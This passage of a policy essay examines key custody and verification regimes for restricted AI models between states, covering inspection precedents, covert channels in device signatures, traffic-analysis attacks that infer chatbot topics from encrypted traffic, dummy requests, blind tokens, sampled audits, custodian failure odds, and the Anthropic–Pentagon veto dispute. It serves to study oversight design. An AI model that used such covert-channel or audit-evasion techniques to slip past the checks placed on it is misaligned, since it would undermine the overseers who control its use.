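Votkinsk suggests that rivals can accept permanent inspectors at a secret site if the rights are mutual and narrow. But CargoScan took about 22 months to go from the treaty's entry into force to routine use. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari estimate in *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?* that AI capabilities change in cycles of 6 to 24 months. An inspection device that took as long as CargoScan to approve could arrive after the machines it was meant for had been replaced. Andersson Sundén and colleagues also expect difficulty recruiting inspectors,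 because international weapons inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year and senior engineers at leading AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million.

### Whether the device is a way in for spies

An operator can object that any foreign device, cable or inspector in its data centre could be used for espionage. The governments that negotiated the INF Treaty had the same fear. In January 1988 the Los Angeles Times' *Verification of Arms Pact May Open Spy Door* reported a defector's story that Soviet officials visiting aircraft plants had worn adhesive soles to pick up metal filings, which revealed the alloys in use. Lifflander (2015), a former inspector at Votkinsk, recalls in *The Curious Incident of the Cat and the Missile* that the Soviets were wary of what CargoScan's X-rays might reveal about their missile's design. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and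 colleagues consider this conflict between openness and security the central political problem for some AI agreements.

The inspection protocol, reproduced by FAS, gave the host many ways to protect itself. The host could reject proposed inspectors within 20 days. It examined their equipment on arrival, and the equipment was then stored at the point of entry under two keys, one for each side. When inspectors wanted photographs of a facility, their escorts took the pictures, and each side kept a copy. The nurse at Votkinsk wrote that the Americans lived on about 2.5 acres, had to ask a day ahead to leave and always went out under escort.

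A model's operator could control a custody device even more tightly by routing the device's only outgoing line through the operator's own computer. That computer would forward only readable requests of a fixed length and format, at fixed times. The operator can't read the key that comes back, because it has to be encrypted, but an incoming message can't carry the operator's data out. Aarne and Petrie similarly imagine military data centres that are cut off from all networks and send out only minimal, verifiable statements of compliance.

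A malicious device could hide a secret in the signature on a readable request. Many signature methods use a number that the signer is supposed to pick at random, and the device could instead choose one that encodes the secret. An accomplice who knew the device's signing key could then recover the secret. AMD's attestations use such a method with 384-bit numbers, so one signature can hold an entire 256-bit data key. Designers can prevent this by using a signature method that allows only one valid signature for each message. The operator would also want to shield the room against radio signals.

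These measures resolve most of the objection as it applies to the device. They work less well for cameras and inspectors, which inevitably observe more than they need to. Custodians also learn about the operator's work from honest requests, and no filter can prevent that.

### Copies outside the sealed machines

Under either arrangement, a single unencrypted copy outside the sealed machines defeats custody meant to limit use. If custody is only insurance against loss, such a copy could be stolen but doesn't defeat the purpose.

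Inspectors at the gate wouldn't catch a copy of a model leaving, because even an 810-gigabyte model fits on a pocket-sized storage drive. They would do better to look for the chips needed to run it. At 16 bits per weight, Llama 3.1 405B needs at least 11 H100 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each just to hold its weights. That takes two ordinary eight-chip servers, or one if each weight is stored in 8 bits. A state could easily hide one or two servers, but not the data centres it would need to serve a whole government. Inspection is therefore better at limiting the scale of undeclared use than at preventing it.

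Even that requires a large effort beyond the declared site. Aarne and Petrie would register and inspect data centres, AI chips without flexHEG protection, chip factories and some chipmaking equipment. They would start with a census based on manufacturers' records and expect intelligence agencies to look for unexplained buildings. They accept that nobody could conclusively prove that a government had no secret data centre.

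Preventing the copy from being made is easier. Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest either securing the training machines and destroying the readable weights as soon as the encrypted version exists, or training inside secure hardware so that even the owner never has readable weights. Destruction requires more trust, because inspectors who watch a drive being shredded can't know whether someone copied it earlier. For a model that already exists, that doubt can never be fully removed.

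Harack and colleagues judge that states cannot verify rules about data-centre computing today but could probably do so after a few years of serious work. One scheme they describe requires purpose-built verification hardware in data centres and a separate data centre that both sides have checked. Recovery-only custody is much less appealing if it is meant to limit use, because the operator would have to accept most of these inspections and the custodians would still have no veto.

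### Microsoft Cloud Germany

Custodians could avoid relying on the operator's guards by running the building themselves. Microsoft tried something similar in Germany. Microsoft (2015) announced that it would offer cloud services from data centres in Magdeburg and Frankfurt, with the German company T-Systems, a subsidiary of Deutsche Telekom, controlling access to customers' data as "data trustee".

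The trustee held the physical and digital keys. According to Microsoft, an engineer who needed to see customer data had to give a reason, such as a support call, and specify an area and a period. The trustee decided whether to allow it, watched the engineer and kept a log that Microsoft couldn't reach. Access then ended automatically. Trustee staff also escorted Microsoft's people around the buildings. To stop Microsoft from giving itself access, an outside authority had to approve every new security certificate. Deutsche Telekom ran two control centres, in Berlin and Magdeburg, so that either could take over if the other failed.

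The trustee arrangement was per-use authorization for maintenance. Only Microsoft needed the trustee's approval for access, and customers used their own data without asking. A restricted model's operator, by contrast, would need approval for ordinary work. The trustee also controlled the buildings, so Microsoft had to ask to come in, an advantage that custodians of a model would usually lack.

Microsoft stopped accepting new customers and adding features to Azure Germany in August 2018 and set its closure for 29 October 2021, according to Microsoft's *Welcome to Azure Germany*. Microsoft's own explanation, given in 2018, was that customers' needs had changed and that the service's isolation from its global network limited the flexibility and consistency they wanted. Microsoft did not blame the trustee's approvals. Isolation would probably cause similar problems for a restricted model, because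 its operators would have to wait for the custodians to inspect each new chip and software update, while operators of unrestricted models could install them at once.

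## What a custodian can learn from authorization requests

The German trustee could judge Microsoft's requests only because Microsoft had to give a reason for each one. Under per-use authorization, the operator of a restricted model may likewise have to tell other governments, possibly including rivals, when, where and why it uses the model.

### What each part of a request gives away

| Part of the request | What a rival might infer from it |
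|---|---|
| Time | Working hours, night alerts, the start of a crisis |
| Site or machine | Which ministry, military command or laboratory uses the model |
| Model and version | How quickly the operator adopts new models, and for which specialities |
| User | Which agencies and people have clearance |
| Amount of computing | The size of a project and how urgent it is |
| Stated purpose | The operator's priorities and worries |
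| Prompt | Nearly everything, including any secrets pasted into it |
| Hash of the prompt | Whether a prompt has come up before, and the text of any prompt the rival can guess |

The stated purpose can reveal sensitive information even when the operator picks it from a short list. Some customers of Google's cloud hold the keys to their own data, so Google has to request a key and give a reason each time it encrypts or decrypts something. Here the customer is the custodian and Google is the operator. Google Cloud's *Justification reason codes* lists a dozen possible reasons. One means that Google is responding to a legal request for data, another that it is investigating security, fraud or abuse, and a third that it suspects an outage. Two of the codes also alert the customer that, within the past seven days, a Google administrator has reset the organisation's main account or Google has used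 emergency access on a nearby resource. Google's customers want this information, but a rival government that received the same codes from a ministry would learn when the ministry had legal trouble, a break-in or a breakdown.

The last row of the table covers designs such as OML, in which the user can send Cheng and colleagues' token issuer a hash of the prompt instead of the prompt itself. Hashing protects a prompt only if it is long and unpredictable. Suppose naval analysts always ask about ship movements in the same sentence, changing only the name of the port. A custodian who has seen the sentence once can hash it with each of the world's roughly 10,000 port names in a fraction of a second and find which result matches the hash it received. The operator can prevent this by adding a long random number to each prompt before hashing it.

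Records of requests are also worth stealing. The Japan Times' *China tapped Google server secrets* (2013) reported that Chinese hackers had reached a Google database with years of information about court orders for surveillance. The orders could have shown China which of its agents the Americans were watching, although it was unclear how much the hackers found out. In November 2024 the FBI and CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, announced that hackers linked to China had broken into several telephone companies and copied information that law enforcement had requested under court orders. If nine custodians each log every request, a thief can steal the log from whichever custodian has the weakest security.

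### Counting requests

Even if the operator encrypts the contents of its requests so that a custodian knows only when one has arrived, the custodian can still count them.

If an operator makes an average of 40 requests a day, and they arrive independently at a steady rate, the daily number follows a Poisson distribution, whose standard deviation is the square root of its average, here about 6.3. A day with 60 requests is 3.2 standard deviations above average, and a count at least that high would happen by chance about once in 18 months. A day with 160 is 19 above and would almost never happen by chance.

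A custodian could see within the first hour that a crisis was beginning. Over an eight-hour working day, 40 requests average five an hour and 160 average 20. When the average is five, the chance of getting 20 or more in an hour is about one in three million.

Real requests are less regular than this, because they bunch around deadlines and meetings. If the standard deviation were twice as large, a day with 60 requests would be unremarkable, but one with 160 would still be more than nine standard deviations above normal. A custodian with a few years of records could also compare past surges with the news and learn how the operator's requests change during a military exercise or a banking crisis.

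Extra fields in a request let the custodian detect smaller events. Suppose the 40 requests come equally from five sites, and one site's requests rise from eight to 20. The total rises to 52, less than two standard deviations above normal, but the site's own count is more than four above. If that site belongs to the navy, the custodian can tell that naval requests have risen, which the total alone would not show.

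A drop in requests can also be informative. A day with 15 requests might be a holiday or a power cut, or it might mean that the operator has started using an unlocked copy elsewhere. Custodians have a legitimate reason to look for unlocked copies, and hiding the count from them removes one of the few signs that one is in use. An operator could also manipulate the count, for example by sending 160 requests for trivial work to look busy during a stand-off.

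### Inferring topics from encrypted traffic

In *Whisper Leak*, Microsoft researchers McDonald and Bar Or (2025) showed that someone who can watch a chatbot's encrypted traffic, but can't decrypt it, can use its pattern to infer the subject of the messages as well as their number. Most chatbots send an answer in small pieces as the model writes it, and encryption hides the words but not the size and timing of each piece.

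Researchers wrote 100 versions of a question about whether money laundering is legal and asked 28 commercial models each version 100 times. They also asked up to 11,716 unrelated questions from Quora. They then trained classifiers to identify the money-laundering conversations from sizes and timings alone, and tested them on 20 versions not used in training.

McDonald and Bar Or projected the results to a setting where only one conversation in 10,000 was about money laundering. For 17 of the 28 models, a classifier set to catch between 5% and 20% of those conversations raised no false alarms. That projection is fragile, because a classifier that wrongly flagged one innocent question in 10,000 would still have at least a 31% chance of flagging none of the 11,716 innocent questions. In real use, it would raise between five and 20 false alarms for each money laundering conversation it caught.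 However, a watcher who sees many conversations from the same person doesn't need to be sure about any one of them.

The researchers tested three defences. Adding random text to each piece of an answer lowered one classifier's overall score from 97.5% to 92.9%. Sending five fragments of text at a time, or mixing in fake messages, helped about as much on the model where these defences worked least well, though the fake messages typically doubled or tripled the traffic. OpenAI and Microsoft have adopted the random text defence, and McDonald and Bar Or thought it probably made the attack impractical with the techniques they knew. But in *NetEcho*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025) recovered on average about 70% of the information in medical and legal conversations despite defences of this kind.

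In the largest follow-up so far, *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks* (September 2026), Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues recorded 60,000 encrypted exchanges with ten models. From the traffic alone, a classifier identified the model 97.7% of the time and the type of prompt, out of six, 76.7% of the time. The researchers also recorded teams of AI agents and identified which of ten kinds of task a team was doing with up to 90.7% accuracy. One agent's traffic was often enough. These were laboratory conditions, with small models running on the researchers' own server and a classifier that chose from a complete list of possible answers. According to *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026), such an attack in practice requires a place on the network path to capture the traffic and trained classifiers for each agent and provider, and the answer it gives is only probable.

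How much of this applies to custody depends on the design. If custodians send a key to secure hardware, the prompts and answers can stay inside the operator's building, so custodians have no traffic to watch. If they approve every prompt, they see when each one is sent and how much computing it requests, which serves in place of message size. An agent that calls the model every few seconds would then produce the kind of pattern that Pouryousef and colleagues could classify. The risk is greatest when a custodian keeps part of the model and runs it for the operator. That custodian sits on the network path, helps produce each fragment of the answer, and receives numbers calculated from the prompt, so it could probably learn more than any eavesdropper.

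### Why Let's Encrypt ended online certificate checks

Websites prove their identity with certificates, which the issuing authority can revoke. For years, browsers could check whether a site's certificate had been revoked by asking the authority through a system called OCSP. Let's Encrypt, one of the largest authorities, switched off its OCSP service on 6 August 2025. *OCSP Service Has Reached End of Life* (Aas, 2025) gives privacy as the main reason, because each check immediately revealed to the authority which website someone at a particular network address was visiting. At its peak, the service handled about 340 billion requests a month.

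Let's Encrypt deliberately kept no record of these visits, but Aas didn't consider that enough, because the authority might record them by accident or a government might legally compel it to. A custodian that promised not to log authorization requests would have the same two problems, and a government custodian could log them without being compelled.

Let's Encrypt now publishes lists of revoked certificates, so a browser can download a whole list and look up a site privately. Custodians could similarly publish a signed statement each morning listing the software they approve and the machines they no longer trust. Every machine would download the same statement, and any machine without that day's statement would stop. The statement would in effect permit any use for one day. Custodians could still switch the model off, but they would learn nothing about its use. Let's Encrypt gave up very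 little by switching to lists, because nobody had wanted it to judge whether a visit to a website was acceptable, but custodians who want to judge each use would give up their main power.

### Schedules, dummy requests and quotas

The simplest way to hide a surge is to send the same number of requests every day. Our operator could send one every three minutes throughout the working day, 160 in all, and fill the unused places with dummy requests. An ordinary day would have 40 real requests and 120 dummies, and each real request would wait 90 seconds on average. To hide night work as well, the operator would have to send requests around the clock, 480 a day.

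The dummy requests must fill the gaps exactly. If the operator instead added a random number of them, averaging 120 a day, the daily total would average 160 with a standard deviation of about 12.6. That variation would hide an extra 20 real requests but not an extra 120, which would raise the total more than nine standard deviations above its average.

Sending the extra messages takes almost no bandwidth, because each is only a few kilobytes, but reading them takes a lot of work. If people review the requests and six of nine custodians must approve each one, the number of readings rises from 240 a day to 960, and three-quarters of those are of dummy requests. The operator would also have to invent plausible purposes for the dummies, and the custodians would have to agree in advance to this deception.

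Dummy requests create a second problem, because custodians answer them with genuine approvals. An operator that collected 120 spare approvals a day could use them for anything. The sealed hardware would therefore have to generate the dummies itself and destroy the approvals it received for them, and the custodians would have to check that its software does both. If a crisis needs more than 20 requests an hour, the operator must either delay urgent work or break the fixed schedule, which would reveal the increase to the custodians.

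A bulk quota needs no dummy requests, because the custodians approve a month's supply of 1,200 runs and the hardware counts them down without sending any messages. A three-day crisis at 160 runs a day would use 360 more runs than usual, so the quota would run out nine days early. The custodians would notice, since chance normally shifts the date by less than a day, but they would learn about the crisis weeks late and wouldn't know which days it had lasted. The operator could hide even this by asking for 2,000 runs every month, but the custodians would then be approving 800 more runs a month than anyone expects it to need.

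### Blind signatures and anonymous tokens

A custodian can also sign an approval without seeing what it is signing. The cryptographer David Chaum described the method, called a blind signature, in 1982. It works like signing the outside of an envelope lined with carbon paper, which copies the signature onto the document inside.

Let the custodian's public key be the pair 55 and 3. To sign a number, the custodian raises it to the power of its private key, 27, and keeps the remainder after division by 55. Anyone can check a signature by cubing it, because raising a number to the 27th power and then cubing it gives back the original number modulo 55.

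The operator wants a signature on the serial number 7. It picks a random number, 4, and cubes it to get 64, which is 9 modulo 55. It multiplies 7 by 9 to get 63, which is 8 modulo 55, and sends 8 to the custodian. The custodian calculates 8²⁷, which is 2 modulo 55, and sends back 2. The operator divides 2 by its random number, 4, modulo 55 and gets 28. This is a valid signature on 7 because 28³ leaves a remainder of 7 when divided by 55.

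The custodian has seen an 8 and a 2. When it later comes across a token with the numbers 7 and 28, it can't tell that this was the one it signed, because the 8 could equally have come from a serial number of 9 and a random number of 28. (Real systems use numbers hundreds of digits long and sign a hash of the serial number.)

For a restricted model, the operator would collect signed tokens and spend one on each run. A single sealed machine could check the tokens itself, and blinding would add little. With several machines, an operator could try to spend the same token on each, so someone has to keep a shared list of used serial numbers. If the custodians keep this list, they see every token when it is spent, but blinding prevents them from linking the token to the site or agency that requested it.

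*The Privacy Pass Architecture* (Davidson, Iyengar and Wood, 2024) describes a system of this type for the web. It began as a way to limit abusive traffic from anonymity services without tracking their innocent users. A visitor passes a test, receives tokens, and later presents them to websites, which can verify the tokens but can't link them to the test.

How well blinding hides a user depends on the size of the group the user could belong to. Davidson and colleagues contrast a group of two with one of 2³², about four billion. If nine states share a restricted model, a token could have come from any of them, but if only one state uses it, the token must be that state's, and blinding can hide only which part of its government is using the model. Each additional bit of information in a token can halve the group.

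Timing can also reveal which site is using a token. At five requests an hour, if a site obtains a token and uses it ten minutes later, there is a 43% chance that nobody else has requested one in between, in which case the custodian knows whose it is. Sites can avoid this by collecting tokens well in advance. But Davidson and colleagues warn of "hoarding", in which many users collect tokens and pass them to one. A state could save tokens over a year when it needs few, or borrow its allies', and use them all on one very large run. To prevent this, custodians would have to limit how many tokens they issue and make old ones expire.

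*Anonymous Credit Tokens* (Schlesinger and Katz, 2026) combines this idea with a quota. In its example, a customer buys 1,000 credits, spends 50 and receives a fresh token worth 950. The issuer sees the amount spent but not the remaining balance, and can't link the payment to the purchase or to the customer's other payments. A future quantum computer might forge such tokens but still couldn't link old ones, which matters to governments whose secrets have to last for decades. If credits stood for hours of computing, each payment would take about 4.5 kilobytes of data for amounts of up to 32 bits.

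Schlesinger and Katz list what their scheme doesn't hide: the network address, the amount spent, the timing, and a "context" value that stays with a token through all its changes. An unusual amount could identify a project, so operators would have to spend in standard amounts. The context value is more dangerous because a custodian could secretly give each state a different one and trace all its spending, so the states would have to compare the values they received. The standards for this scheme and for a related one in Yun's *Privacy Pass Issuance Protocol for Anonymous Rate-Limited Credentials* (2026) were still drafts in early 2026.

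### An approving machine that keeps no log

Blind signatures can enforce a quota but can't block a forbidden use. The custodians could block one without learning what was requested by leaving the decision to a sealed machine. The operator sends the machine the full request, encrypted so that nobody else can read it. The machine applies a rule that the custodians and the operator have agreed on, signs or refuses, and erases the request. Attestation lets the operator confirm beforehand that the machine's software has no function for keeping records.

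This is better than a promise like the one Let's Encrypt made about its visitors. A government could still order the custodian to install software that keeps a log, but the software's fingerprint would then change and the operator could stop sending requests. Hackers would also have no database to steal.

The drawback is that no person reviews anything. If the rule contains a mistake, the custodians have no past requests that could reveal it. The arrangement also reverses the usual problem with secure hardware, because the machine may be in a custodian's building and the operator has to worry about physical attacks by the people who look after it. Whoever runs the network connection can still count the requests, so the operator also needs to send them on a fixed schedule.

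### Blind approval followed by a sealed audit

Custodians could instead approve runs without knowing what they are and inspect a random sample later. The most detailed plan for such inspections is Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research organisation concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. The plan is meant to check compliance with a treaty between rival states and doesn't involve custody of keys. Nobody has built the complete system.

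In Cankaya's design, devices on the data centre's cables record what the operator's machines do. The operator keeps these records, and the other side receives only signed hashes of them. Later the other side picks some hashes at random, and the operator must submit the matching records to a sealed evaluation room in the data centre. Computers in the room check that the records match the hashes and that the work obeyed the rules, and only an answer in an agreed format leaves the room. Neither side has to trust the other's chips, because each can repeat the calculations on its own and compare the results. Cankaya wants the equipment to cost less than 10% of the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%.

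One check is to rerun the sampled work and see whether the result matches. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) also describes this method, but warns that random samples are unlikely to catch cheating that leaves traces at only a few points.

In a custody system, the hash could serve as the authorization request. Suppose the operator makes 40 runs a day and the custodians audit a random 5% of them, or two a day. If the operator misuses the model once a week, the custodians have a 93% chance of catching at least one case within a year. Cankaya argues that this is enough to deter a state that wants its cheating to stay secret, since a single discovery ruins the plan. But if the operator cheats only once, the chance of catching it is 5%, and the audit happens after the run is over. An audit therefore can't replace a veto over something a state would do once and wouldn't mind admitting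 afterwards, such as a cyberattack on the first day of a war.

If the operator sends one hash for each run, the hashes still reveal how much work it is doing. Sending one hash an hour, covering every run in that hour, would hide this. False alarms are a more awkward leak, because the operator can disprove one only by revealing more. If the computers in the sealed room wrongly flag one audited run in 1,000, there will be a false alarm about every 16 months. Cankaya says the two sides must agree beforehand on how disclosure would increase step by step. A custodian that wanted the operator's secrets would have a reason to make alarms more frequent.

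### What a custodian can still refuse

Each of these remedies leaves the custodian with less to base a refusal on:

| What the custodian sees | What it can check before the run | What it can still infer |
|---|---|---|
| The full prompt | Software, machine, computing and content | Nearly everything |
| Software, machine, computing, expiry date and a stated purpose | The first four, and whether the purpose would be acceptable if true | Priorities, active sites, crises |
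| The same without the purpose | Software, machine, computing and expiry date | Active sites, crises |
| A blinded token | Whether the operator has used up its quota | Crises, unless requests follow a schedule |
| Nothing, because it publishes one approval a day for everyone | Whether the model should run at all that day | Nothing about use |

Cryptography can ease this conflict when the check is a calculation. For example, Schlesinger and Katz's scheme lets an operator prove that it has enough credits without showing its balance. More general methods, called zero-knowledge proofs, could in principle show that a request comes from a registered machine without revealing which one, and Cankaya expects them to replace the sealed evaluation room if they become practical. But no calculation can establish what someone intends to do with an answer. A person or a very capable program would have to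 judge that from the details the operator most wants to hide.

Operators will also tend to state their purposes vaguely, and custodians may let them. Google has a code for requests where a technical problem prevented a more precise reason, and it recommends that customers approve these requests to reduce the risk of an outage. Google Cloud's *View and act on justifications* warns that refusing the two most common reasons makes the customer's service unavailable. Custodians who know that a refusal could stop a hospital's computers would be under similar pressure to accept "routine government work" as a purpose.

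A group of states could at least limit who sees the requests. Under a 6-of-9 rule, the operator needs only six approvals and could ask the six members it trusts most. The other three would learn nothing from the request but would have no say in it. Rivals would be unlikely to join on those terms, though allies might accept them.

It seems reasonable to base what a request discloses on what the custodians would refuse. If they would object only to unapproved software or excessive computing, they don't need a stated purpose, and asking for one creates an intelligence risk for no benefit. If they insist on judging purposes, the operator has to accept that they will learn a lot about its work.

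### What recovery-only custody reveals

Under recovery-only custody, the custodians learn nothing from ordinary use, because the operator sends them no requests. They would not know whether the operator ran the model 40 times a day or 40,000.

Custodians can tell how fast the operator is developing models from the dates of deposits, because each new version needs one. They can also tell roughly how large the model is from the size of the encrypted file. The operator can hide both by depositing a file of the same padded size on fixed dates, whether or not there is a new version. This takes extra storage and leaves a new version without a backup until the next date.

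A recovery claim reveals much more. It shows that the operator has lost its working copy or key, perhaps in a fire, a cyberattack or an attack on its territory, and currently can't use the model. The public log and the two-week delay that protect against false claims make this worse, because every government that reads the log would know about the weakness while it lasted. Frequent drills could give some cover if outsiders couldn't tell them from real claims in the log. The custodians would still know the difference, because they would use the real key for a real claim.

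An operator in a conflict might therefore delay a claim or never make one. It can avoid this choice by keeping a spare sealed machine at another site, with its own wrapped copy of the data key. Switching to the spare reveals nothing to anyone, and the operator would need the custodians only if it lost both machines.

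## Whether the model can be used in an emergency

In an emergency, custodians can fail an operator in three ways. The operator may be unable to reach them, for instance because an attack has cut the network. They may also take too long to decide, or they may refuse the request.

| Failure | Per-use authorization | Recovery-only custody |
|---|---|---|
| The operator can't reach the custodians | The model stops when the current approval runs out | The model keeps running, but the operator can't replace a lost key or copy |
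| The custodians decide too slowly | New work waits | Only a recovery waits |
| The custodians refuse | The model stays locked | The model keeps running unless the operator needs a recovery |

Recovery-only custody is clearly better in an emergency as long as the operator's own machines survive. If a missile or a fire destroys them, the operator needs its custodians as much as it would under per-use authorization. It must also find new sealed machines and fetch the encrypted file from a distant site. The two-week wait that protects against false claims could outlast the emergency, as it would have outlasted the 13-day Cuban missile crisis.

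### The chance that enough custodians respond

If each of n custodians responds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that at least k of them respond is

P = Σ C(n, i) × pⁱ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, summed from i = k to i = n

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i custodians out of n. For a 6-of-9 rule with p = 0.95, the chances of exactly six, seven, eight and nine responses are 0.77%, 6.29%, 29.85% and 63.02%, which add up to 99.9%. If the rule requires all nine, only the last figure counts.

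| Chance that each custodian responds | At least six of nine respond | All nine respond |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 99.9% | 63% |
| 0.9 | 99% | 39% |
| 0.7 | 73% | 4% |
| 0.5 | 25% | 0.2% |

If p = 0.95, an operator making 40 requests a day would have about one failure every 39 days under the 6-of-9 rule, compared with about 15 a day under unanimity.

The value of p has to account for all three failures, because an approval counts only if the request arrives, the custodian decides in time and the answer is yes. Suppose that in a crisis the chances of these are 98%, 90% and 80% for each custodian (invented figures). Then p is their product, about 0.71, and the 6-of-9 rule works 74% of the time. A perfect communications network would raise that only to 77%, while custodians who agreed 95% of the time instead of 80% would raise it to 96%. Satellite links and backup generators are worth having,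 but they help little if the main problem is that custodians may refuse.

The same formula applies to a recovery claim, though a claimant can usually keep trying for days. Even without that advantage, recovery-only custody fails less often, because most crises don't destroy the operator's access. If one crisis in 20 destroys that access, and the custodians fail to produce six approvals 27% of the time, the operator can't use the model in about 1.4% of crises, compared with 27% under per-use authorization.

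### Custodians who fail together

These figures assume that custodians fail independently, which is least true in a crisis. Custodians may use the same approval software or the same undersea cable. If a shared fault stops all nine from responding 1% of the time, the 6-of-9 rule fails about 1.1% of the time instead of 0.06%, and adding more custodians with the same fault wouldn't help.

Allies also tend to agree and refuse together. Suppose the five members of the Five Eyes alliance in Forethought's proposed project always gave the same answer. With p = 0.95 for the alliance as a whole and for each of the other four founders, the chance of success falls from 99.9% to 95%, the same as with a single custodian. Under a unanimity rule, voting together raises the chance that all nine approve from 63% to 77%, because the allies' five approvals depend on one decision.

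A good annual average can hide this problem. Suppose each custodian responds 99% of the time on an ordinary day but only half the time in a crisis, and a year has five days of crisis. The operator would get its six approvals about 99% of the time over the year, but would fail to get them on about three-quarters of its attempts during the crisis.

An enemy may also cause the failure deliberately. Under a 6-of-9 rule, it can lock the model by cutting off any four custodians, without attacking the operator. Custodians in weakly defended countries would therefore become targets in wars their countries aren't fighting. Under recovery-only custody, an enemy gains nothing from cutting off the custodians unless it can also destroy the operator's working copies.

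### Cloud customers who hold their own keys

Some companies already depend on an outside key for their daily work. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, has offered "external key stores" since 2022. AWS stores the customer's data encrypted with data keys, but the key that decrypts those data keys stays in a device that the customer runs outside AWS. When AWS needs a data key, it sends that device a request, which fails if no answer arrives within 250 milliseconds.

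AWS states in its documentation that the customer is responsible for keeping the device available. In the documentation for its own version, Google warns that it has no control over whether the outside key is available and can't recover the data if the customer loses the key.

A virtual disk that is already attached to a running AWS server keeps working when the customer's key device stops responding, because the server's hardware holds the unwrapped data key. Once detached, the disk can't be attached again until the device responds. A model whose custodians approve each loading would behave in much the same way, and once loaded could run for weeks without them. But an emergency can bring a power cut, which would force the machines to restart. The operator would then need approval to reload the model, and might be unable to reach the custodians.

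The customer here is the custodian and the cloud company is the operator, as with the reasons Google gives for its key requests. The customer also suffers if its key device fails, so it has good reason to pay for a spare. But a government that holds a key to another country's model loses little when that model stops running. An agreement would have to create that incentive some other way, perhaps by making custodians depend on each other's approvals for their own models.

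### Apple's slow server

On 12 November 2020, many Mac users found that programs took minutes to open or wouldn't open at all. Before opening a program from an outside developer, a Mac could ask an Apple server whether Apple had revoked the developer's certificate, a kind of online check that Let's Encrypt has since abandoned. The server became extremely slow that day as Apple released a new version of its operating system.

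Apple had designed Macs to skip the check and open the program if they couldn't reach the server, such as when they had no internet connection. But a connected Mac kept waiting for the slow server, so users could fix the problem by disconnecting from the internet. Apple later promised better protection against server failure and a way to opt out of the checks.

Custody designers should apply this lesson by testing what the hardware does when an answer comes late or half the answers are missing, as well as when the connection is down. But they can't copy Apple's decision to carry on without an answer, because an operator facing a refusal would unplug the cable to get around it. Opening an unchecked program is usually a small risk for a Mac user, but a restricted model has to stay locked when no answer arrives, so any technical fault that blocks an answer has the same effect as a veto.

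### A call to Anthropic during a missile attack

In 2026 the US Department of War (the Pentagon) broke with Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude AI models, and accused it of seeking a veto over military operations. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to add a clause permitting "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions on the Pentagon's use but kept its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

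In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), wrote that the company's reasons were that current AI was not reliable enough to select and attack targets without people, and that surveillance law had not caught up with what AI could do. He also wrote that the Pentagon, not private companies, "makes military decisions".

At a meeting in December 2025, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, asked Amodei whether Anthropic's ban on autonomous weapons would get in the way if hypersonic missiles were flying towards the United States and Claude could help to stop them. Albergotti (2026) first reported the exchange in *Pentagon’s Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks*, which gave two conflicting accounts of the answer. People familiar with the administration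 said Amodei had told the Pentagon to check with Anthropic during the attack. People familiar with Anthropic's view said the company had offered an exception for missile defence. Anthropic's spokesman called the first account "patently false" and said that every version of the proposed contract had allowed missile defence.

A defence official gave a similar version, this time involving an intercontinental nuclear missile, in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *The hypothetical nuclear attack that escalated the Pentagon’s showdown with Anthropic*. The official described Amodei's answer as an invitation to call so that "we'd work it out", which Anthropic again denied. The article dates the meeting to January, but Michael later told the California court that it took place on 4 December, and that Anthropic's leaders had said the Pentagon "would have to call Anthropic in real time" for an exception to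 one of its red lines.

In the Pentagon's account, Anthropic decides about a single use while the missiles are in the air, whereas in Anthropic's account the contract already approves the whole category of use, so nobody has to call. An intercontinental missile takes about half an hour to arrive, so if a call failed in any of the three ways, there might be no time to try again. Approval in advance avoids all three, but only if the negotiators anticipated the emergency. A Pentagon official objected even to advance approval, telling Albergotti, "You can't lead tactical ops by exception."

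The Pentagon grew more afraid of a refusal after American forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January 2026 and an Anthropic executive then questioned a contractor about Claude's role. Michael wrote that the episode gave the Pentagon serious reason to fear that Anthropic might disable Claude, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Anthropic denied having expressed concern. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California treated it as undisputed that Amodei had told the Pentagon the company did not object to Claude's use in the operation. A custodian would probably have to ask such questions regularly, and an operator at war may take each one as a warning that the next request will fail.

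On 24 February Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Amodei that other suppliers "would never hold any veto power over" the Pentagon, and gave Anthropic three days to accept the clause. The company refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth accused the company of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions" of the military. The Pentagon then formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which shut it out of military systems.

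Hegseth nevertheless required Anthropic to keep supplying Claude for up to six months during the changeover, so the Pentagon was relying on a company that it said might fail it in the middle of an operation. AP's *Anthropic seeks to debunk Pentagon's claims about its control over AI technology* reports that OpenAI agreed to supply its technology to the military after the break. But an operator under a treaty might have no replacement, because the same restrictions could cover every comparable model.

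### What Anthropic could switch off

In its *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), filed on 22 April, Anthropic told a federal appeals court that it had no technical means to exercise a veto. According to the brief, once the Pentagon had deployed Claude on its classified networks, Anthropic could not see how anyone used it, alter it or shut it off, and had no "back door or remote kill switch". The brief also said that the deployed model did not change by itself and that the government tested each new version before using it. Anthropic said it had never asked for a role in approving operations and had offered contract language disavowing such a role.

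Claude would therefore have kept running if Anthropic had stopped responding. By that test, the company was neither kind of custodian, because it held no key that the Pentagon needed and its restrictions existed only as written terms.

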